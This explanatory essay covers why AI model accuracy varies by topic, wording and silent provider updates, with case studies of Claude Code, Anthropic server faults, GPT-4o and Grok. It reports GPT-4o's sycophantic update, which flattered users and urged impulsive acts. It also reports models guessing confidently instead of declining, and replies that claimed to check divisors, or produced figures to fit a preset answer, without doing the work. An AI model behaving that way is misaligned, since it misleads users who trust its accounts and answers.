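After a model learns from text, its developers train it further by rewarding particular kinds of output. OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 to reason through problems. McCoy's follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), found that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests but showed the same kinds of pattern. Developers can assign rewards most easily when a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, so this training probably improves accuracy in those subjects more than in, say, literary history.

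Later training also affects what a model does when it doesn't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, without search or other tools, and told the models to decline if they were unsure. They measured accuracy and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

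GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means that out of every 100 questions, it got 39 right and about 49 wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 right and about 31 wrong, which is three fewer correct answers than GPT-5 and about 18 fewer wrong ones.

Jackson and colleagues blame guessing on benchmarks that reward it over an admission of ignorance. Developers can evidently reduce guessing without teaching the model many new facts. On the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. An update can also make a model answer more often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less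 often than Mythos 5 did, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

### The language of the question

Most languages have far less text online than English, but this now makes little difference to how the strongest models score on standard tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on a translated version of MMLU, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English.

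| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

If Haiku 5.5 answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78 correctly in Yoruba. A company that tested its chatbot in English with Fable and then switched to Haiku to save money could lose much more accuracy in Yoruba than in Spanish.

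The test uses the same questions in each language, so it doesn't show whether a model knows what Yoruba speakers are likely to ask about. Anthropic also tests its models on culturally specific questions in English and ten Indian languages, where Fable 5.1 scored 93.0%. That figure is an average, so the model could still be weak in one of the languages. The models also ran at their highest effort setting, which costs more than many developers will want to pay.

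### Looking things up and running code

A model that can search can look up answers it hasn't memorised. In *Think Before You Link*, Wikipedia search improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 3.8% over the whole dataset and by 18.8% on the subjects with the sparsest database entries. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on rare subjects, which makes sense because a model can't work out a fact such as a date of birth by reasoning alone.

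Search tools, like language models, do worse on obscure subjects. Search failures caused 72% of the errors that remained in *Think Before You Link*. *With Argus Eyes* explains that dense retrievers, which look for documents with a similar meaning to the question, work best on subjects that were common in their own training data. On simple questions about particular people and places, these retrievers do much worse than an older method that matches keywords. The model also has to know enough to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it may need to recognise an acronym before it can look anything up.

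Running code helps with a different kind of unevenness. A program can sort a list in reverse alphabetical order as easily as in alphabetical order, so GPT-4's difficulty with reverse order would have mattered little if it had written and run one. Tools can therefore greatly change accuracy on a topic without any change to the model, and a chatbot's record with search turned on is a poor guide to the same model's accuracy without search.

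### Knowing two facts and comparing them wrongly

A model may not use relevant facts even when it can state them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. Several models gave good figures but still chose the wrong river. Ranking the rivers by a model's own figures gave the right answer more often than asking the model to compare them.

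Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the models were following three cues: which river the question named first, which was more famous, and which tended to appear near words such as "longest". Famous rivers often are longer, so a model that follows fame can look as if it knows the lengths. To separate the two, they selected comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

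risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. For fame, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. The order of the names had the largest effect, with a ratio of nearly 2 in one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with 32 billion parameters used their own figures more when those figures were accurate, but the smallest models did not.

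Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points but didn't make them fully consistent. In many of the chains of reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose a river first and then produce lengths to match. None of the models is larger than 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial systems may do better. But the result is a reason not to treat "rivers" as a single topic, because a model's accuracy on questions about the length of a river isn't enough to tell how well it compares two rivers.

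### Errors on easy questions

Whatever the subject, a person who can solve its hard problems can usually be trusted with the easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether this holds for several families of language models. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy, but even after they were made larger and trained to follow instructions, no questions were easy enough that a user could stop checking the answers. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, commenting on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions they might have avoided.

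The models in that study are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the errors still happened, but not how often.

The more recent system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a test of difficult problems in biological data analysis. The model solved 90.3% of the problems that human experts had solved and 44.1% of those the experts had failed to solve. How hard a problem is for humans therefore helps predict whether the model will solve it, but a user who sees it solve one of the harder problems still can't assume that it will solve the next easier one. Even the problems the experts solved are hard by everyday standards, so these figures don't show how often the model fails at simple arithmetic.

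### Comparing one field with another

According to September 2026 figures in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it scored only 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

The two tests differ in difficulty as well as topic, and Humanity's Last Exam contains mathematics too, so Astra's scores don't show that it is superb at mathematics and mediocre at everything else. Benchmark writers can lower the average score by removing questions that current models get right. Jackson and colleagues, for example, tried their questions on models from many companies to make sure that the final set was challenging. A fair comparison between fields would need questions of matched difficulty, perhaps ones that the same share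 of specialists in each field can answer.

Comparing models within a field avoids this problem, because they all answer the same questions. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These rankings use an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so they reflect both knowledge and willingness to decline to answer.

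The best overall index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard has since risen from 4.8 to 44, scored by GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. The leaderboard's chart of fields rescales the scores in each field so that they run from the worst model to the best. A law firm can use the chart to help choose between models, but not to tell whether a given model is better at law than at medicine.

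### Where one topic ends

Suppose a model answers 80% of medical questions correctly. Three-quarters of the questions are about common diseases, where it is right 90% of the time, and one-quarter are about rare diseases, where it is right 50% of the time. A single figure for medicine would hide this difference, and separate figures for common and rare diseases would still hide any difference between, say, rare diseases in children and in adults.

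Dividing topics more finely can only increase the variation between them or leave it the same. If topic k makes up a share qₖ of the questions and has accuracy Rₖ, and R̄ is the overall accuracy, a standard measure of the variation is

V = Σ qₖ · (Rₖ − R̄)²

Splitting one topic into parts a and b adds

qₐ · q_b ÷ (qₐ + q_b) × (Rₐ − R_b)²

to V, and this amount is never negative. In the medical example, it is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.4², or 0.03. The standard deviation goes from zero to 17 points, although nothing about the model has changed.

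Which model is better at software questions can depend on the programming language. Aigazine, a news site, reported that on AA-Omniscience's programming questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 34 for Python and 56 for JavaScript, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 and 50. The ranking can also change within an even narrower topic, such as laboratory protocols in molecular biology. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 by 19.5 points at understanding and extending protocols, but trailed it by about 1 point at finding and fixing errors in them.

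Topics could be split until every question was its own topic, but testers run out of data long before then. AA-Omniscience averages about 143 questions per topic, so a model with 60% accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way on each topic. The public sample is a tenth of the size, with about 14 questions per topic and a margin of roughly 26 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public sample to judge individual fields. A very fine breakdown will therefore show large differences between topics even if most of them are due to chance.

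No single way of dividing questions into topics is correct, which matters when choosing the reference class (the group of past cases) used to predict whether the next answer will be accurate. The most useful divisions separate questions with very different accuracy and use features that a person can recognise before asking. One such feature is whether a disease is rare, which a doctor will often know.

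### General ability and single answers

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single factor of general ability can account for much of the difference between models' scores. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index and also lead on AA-Omniscience. The two rankings overlap partly because AA-Omniscience is one of the index's ten tests.

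A model's general ability is a better guide to how much it knows than to how often it hallucinates. Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones clearly knew more but didn't consistently hallucinate less. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on general ability but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they so often answered when they should have declined.

A general factor also describes differences between models, whereas a user usually asks one model about several subjects. If model A beats model B by 10 points in every field, general ability explains the whole difference between them, but both could still score 40 points lower in medicine than in history.

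General ability explains much less of the variation in single answers. Suppose half of all questions go to a model that is right 70% of the time and half to one that is right 90% of the time, and that general ability accounts for the entire gap. Overall accuracy is 80%. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of single answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the variance between the two models is 0.1² = 0.01. Knowing which model gave an answer therefore explains about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right. The better model is worth choosing, but one in ten of its answers will still be wrong, and knowing its general ability doesn't help identify which ones.

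## How a model can change behind an unchanged name

A model's reliability would vary with wording and topic even if nobody ever updated it. Companies also update the systems they sell, often without changing the name. The result is behavioural drift, a change over time in how a system offered under one name responds to the same inputs. Drift can come from new weights or from changes to the software around the model.

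### The parts that can change

New weights can change any answer, because every score the model computes depends on them. The weights may belong to a new model or come from further training of the old one. Training aimed at one kind of answer can also change others, so a company that trains a model to improve its coding may change how it answers questions about history.

Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, and coarser rounding saves money but can change a model's answers. A common 16-bit format, bf16, can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If "Canberra" scores 20.05 and "Sydney" 20.01, both become 20, and the software has to break a tie that rounding created. Such close calls are probably rare on easy questions. Companies that run the same open model can also choose different precisions. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses that it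 runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but Groq doesn't disclose its precision for that model, so a customer can't tell whether the two services are equivalent.

The prompt includes the system prompt, search results and earlier turns of the conversation, so a change to any of them is in effect a rewording that the user doesn't see. A company might add a line asking for short answers, and the model might leave out a step it needed. A search tool with a new index may retrieve a different document. The model also has no memory of a conversation beyond the text the software sends with each new message. If the software trims that text to save money, the model can lose something the user said an hour ago.

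The way software handles earlier turns can greatly affect a model's performance on long tasks. Suppose a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, each of which takes hundreds of moves. It wins 90% of the games when the software keeps its notes on earlier moves in the prompt, but 60% when the software drops the older notes. A provider that switched from the first software to the second would lower the score by 30 points without changing the model. A single factual question has no earlier steps to remember, so performance on it probably depends much less on this software.

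Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally improves the answer but takes longer and costs more. The company chooses the default effort setting.

A change to the router can also affect accuracy. Suppose a chatbot sends 80% of its questions to a model that is right 90% of the time and the rest to a cheaper one that is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 86%. If the company starts splitting the questions evenly, accuracy falls to 80%, although neither model has changed.

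Safety filters check the question or the reply and can block either. A stricter filter will turn some correct answers into refusals, for instance when a nurse asks what dose of a drug is dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. The same model might therefore answer a question through one service and refuse it through the other.

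These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that when a closed model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same, they can't directly tell whether the company changed the model itself or how it runs the model.

### How an alias moves

When a program sends a request to an alias, the provider's servers look up which snapshot the alias currently stands for. If the provider points the alias to a new snapshot, every program that uses the alias gets the new model with its next request, without any change to the program's code.

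The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. When DeepSeek upgraded both "deepseek-chat" and its separate coding model to DeepSeek V2.5, it kept the two old names so that existing programs would still run, but this couldn't ensure that they would get the same answers. If a developer had checked 200 of the model's answers, spread evenly over the ten releases, only 20 would have come from the latest one.

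DeepSeek documented these updates, so a developer who read its release notes could work out when the model had changed. Google also discloses that the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Groq automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

Choosing a snapshot instead of an alias only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old snapshots. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until September 10. Two companies using the same snapshot could therefore have to replace it 143 days apart.

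### Claude Code in spring 2026

Outsiders measured large differences between two 2023 versions of GPT-4 but could only guess at the causes. A few companies have since explained their own incidents in detail. One of the fullest accounts is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026). For over a month, some users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

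On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 had occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company changed the default back to high.

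The second change affected Claude's access to its own earlier reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The software should have done this once per session, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was taking each step. It became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until April 10.

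On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The same day, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the line made Claude write worse code. It affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 until Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Anthropic did not say how many people each change affected. The first would have affected anyone who left the effort setting alone, while the second affected only people who came back to an idle session. The two overlapped from March 26 to April 7, and none of the three changes was in force from April 10 to April 16. Two colleagues using the same model could easily have disagreed about whether it had got worse, and both been right about their own sessions. Anthropic said the combined effect "looked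 like broad, inconsistent degradation".

Internal tests failed in a different way for each change. They showed that lower effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced waiting, and Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept that tradeoff. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the new line in the system prompt. Anthropic later used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss, and it comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't show how much worse Claude Code was at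 a typical user's work.

The changes did not affect the API. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API every day that spring would have found nothing wrong, even while people using the same model in Claude Code had good reason to complain. Some developers were still affected, because the changes also reached Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

Anthropic announced and explained the change in effort in a message inside the product. It mentions no such notice for the other two changes, and seems not to have announced them until it published its account.

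### Faults in Claude's servers in 2025

Three earlier faults in Anthropic's servers did affect the API. They made Claude worse for some users in August and September 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The longest-lasting problem was a routing error. From August 5, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens, and those servers gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

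An average like 0.8% understates what some people experienced, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

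On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A reply in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault came from rounding. Some steps in the software compared probabilities as 16-bit numbers and others as 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the company gives both August 25 and August 26), engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens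 quickly. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. In the Canberra example, the model could still give "Canberra" the highest score, but the software might leave it out and answer "Sydney".

A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, so whether the shortcut failed could depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports that fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault in that model.

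Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on its own platform on September 16 and on Bedrock on September 18. It published its account on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began. The company denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

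### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's best-known incident involved new weights. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

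OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests before launch were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results and user response, which it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a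 day. Between Thursday and Tuesday, the model that ChatGPT's users knew as GPT-4o changed from the old version to the new one, then to the new one with different instructions, and then back to the old one.

OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it did not actively announce it. It admits that it explained too little about the changes in its release notes. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since releasing the model in May 2024. After the rollback, it promised to tell users about future updates even if they seemed minor.

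OpenAI's account describes the model's manner and gives no figures for factual accuracy. The two are related, since a sycophantic model is more likely to agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer. But the incident isn't evidence that GPT-4o became worse at, say, geography.

### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how, in the early hours of May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other things. The cause was a change to the system prompt. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made the change without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific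 time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI published its explanation within two days and referred to the incident as having happened the day before, so the faulty prompt was probably in use for a day or less. The company had a review process for changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got around it. xAI did not say who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

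In a similar incident in February, Grok had briefly suppressed unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that an employee had told it to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change once users began pointing it out, according to the news report *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. An omitted source is harder to spot than an irrelevant remark about South Africa, and a user who asked only one question would have had little reason to suspect anything.

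After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. Readers can now see later changes to the published text, but they can't always tell from it what caused an earlier answer. Around the same time, Grok cast doubt on the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible.

### Why a better average can hide losses

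Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their changes before release and saw mostly reassuring results. Narrow tests were part of the problem, but even a broad test can miss losses if the company looks only at the average score.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. An update fixes 50 of the 100 wrong answers and breaks 30 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, so the company can truthfully announce an improvement. But 30 answers that a user could rely on are now wrong. A question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly is called a negative flip.

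If F is the share of questions that an update fixes and B is the share that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = F − B

The average shows only the difference between the number of answers an update fixes and the number it breaks. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, an update that fixes 20 wrong answers and breaks none raises the average by 2 percentage points, and so does one that fixes all 100 wrong answers and breaks 80 right ones. After the second update, nearly 9% of the answers that used to be right are wrong.

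Someone new to the model is better off with 92% accuracy than 90%. For an experienced user, the losses may matter more than the gains. If they have learned which 900 questions the model can answer and no longer check those answers, they won't notice the 30 new errors. They still avoid or double-check the other 100, so the 50 improvements don't help much until they discover them.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) also count some changes from one wrong answer to another. They argue that users may have learned to cope with a model's particular mistakes, so a different mistake can still cause trouble.

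Published rates use two different denominators. Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, which gives 3% in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions that the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The gap between the two rates is larger for weaker models. If the old version had been right on only 300 questions, 30 negative flips would still be 3% of all questions but 10% of those it got right.

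### How often updates break correct answers

The best measurements for recent commercial models come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. The table below shows the results for the two successive updates, and its last two columns give shares of all questions.

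| Update | Questions | Change in average accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
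| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Answers to some questions got reliably worse even where the average rose by more than 7 points, and answers to others got reliably better where it fell. Chance is unlikely to explain much of this. Xu and Wu repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shuffling the labels showing which version had given each answer. For each row, at least 950 of these shuffles produced no reliable changes.

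The rates are probably higher than for everyday questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often right on some attempts and wrong on others, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. When they screened MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, only 2 of 30 questions had such mixed results.

Part of the decline in the last row comes from formatting. Accuracy at following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking program tolerated small differences in format. The decline therefore mainly affects developers whose programs need an exact format.

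Losses can also concentrate in one field. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy on the knowledge questions rose, but accuracy on the medical ones fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. It then rose to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were only 57 medical questions, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

A simple count of negative flips includes chance changes as well as real losses. Xu and Wu compared one answer per question from each version, as an ordinary benchmark run would. Across all their comparisons, 6.5% of the answers went from right to wrong, but only half of those were on questions that had become reliably worse. The same caution applies to *Test Before You Deploy*, a small study by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026). Code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one task passed every test one day, but its code for the same task failed a test the next day. The researchers suggest that Anthropic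 had silently changed its servers, but an unchanged model could easily produce the same result.

The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of their two datasets, so at least a fifth of the grades stopped matching the human ones. With instructions based on a list of questions the passage should answer, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

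Among the small open models in the same study, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised agreement on the two datasets from about 23% to between 36% and 41%, but with a negative-flip rate of 6.7%. If that rate is a share of all grades, as the totals elsewhere in the study suggest, Llama 3.1 got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that Llama 3 had got right.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared the same two Llama versions on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the newer version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points and results got worse on 12.7% of the questions, though Cacioli's check found that chance could have produced that many. The new Llama tended to get worse at physics and the new Qwen at law, so knowing what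 one company's update had damaged would not have helped to predict what the other's would.

All these rates come from comparisons of named releases. If a provider moves an alias from one of those releases to the next, people using the alias get the same flips without choosing when. The rates don't apply to a new line in a system prompt or a stricter filter. Such a change could break far fewer answers or, as with Grok, affect replies on almost any subject.

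Sheng and Lu tested whether updates are more likely to break answers that the old model was unsure about. For five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared pairs of answers, one that had flipped from right to wrong and one that had stayed right. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident in the flipped answer in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update. On a set of programming tasks, the figure was only 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%, but each update had at most 17 flips to study. Some of the broken answers were to easy questions. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer marked correct, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

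## How to tell a real change from noise and from rising expectations

A chatbot can seem to get worse because the company has changed it, because the user has had a run of bad luck with an unchanged model, or because the user has come to expect more of it. The best-known attempt to measure such a decline dates from 2023, and its most famous result depended heavily on the choice of questions.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

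In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. One task was to decide whether a number, such as 17077, was prime. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

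The researchers asked about 500 different numbers, although Fortune's article gives the impression that they asked about 17077 repeatedly. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) points out that all 500 were prime. A program that always answers "yes" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "no" scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime). The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. In most cases none of the four versions did the arithmetic. One typical reply listed the divisors to check and then gave a result without checking any. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four were equally bad at the task.

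Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composites to their test and reported a fall from 84% to 51%. This drop is much smaller than the original one but still large, and the 84% doesn't fit the idea that the March version was just guessing "prime". If half the numbers were prime and that version again got 97.6% of them right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right. The two teams may have used composites of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't score by ruling out numbers that were even or ended in 5.

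The programming results depended even more on how they were marked. At first, Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted a program as correct only if the whole reply ran as it stood, and GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, despite being told to write only code, and the marks stopped the replies from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June ones passed, so GPT-4 had become better at writing code even though it followed that instruction less well.

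Some declines remain on closer inspection. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. But all these figures compare two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered as different versions, so they are not evidence that OpenAI secretly changed either one.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model has a capability if it can do something given a suitable prompt. Its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Most capabilities come from the first and most expensive stage of training, which takes months for the largest models and which companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and companies do it regularly. It can bring out or suppress a capability, so we would expect a model's behaviour to vary much more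 than its capabilities. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their finding by saying that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

In another of the 2023 tests, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had GPT-4 count happy numbers, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. (Seven is happy because it leads to 49, 97, 130, 10 and 1.) The instruction raised accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June. A user who had learned to include the instruction would have seen accuracy fall by 48 points, even though accuracy without it rose slightly.

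The distinction is sound but hard to apply. Even if a tester can't find a prompt that restores the old accuracy, an untried one might, so "no evidence of lost capability" is a fairly weak finding. The argument about training costs also holds only while a name refers to the same underlying model. When a provider points an alias at a model trained from scratch, capabilities can change too.

A change in a model's behaviour can do a user the same damage as a loss of capability. People build up habits and prompts that work for them, often by trial and error, and a person who keeps typing the same question gets fewer correct answers in either case. A new prompt may undo a change in behaviour, whereas a user whose model has lost a capability needs another model or a tool. Even when a new prompt would work, the user needs time to notice the problem and find one. A developer may not get that time,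 because a program that customers are already using can break on the day the model's behaviour changes.

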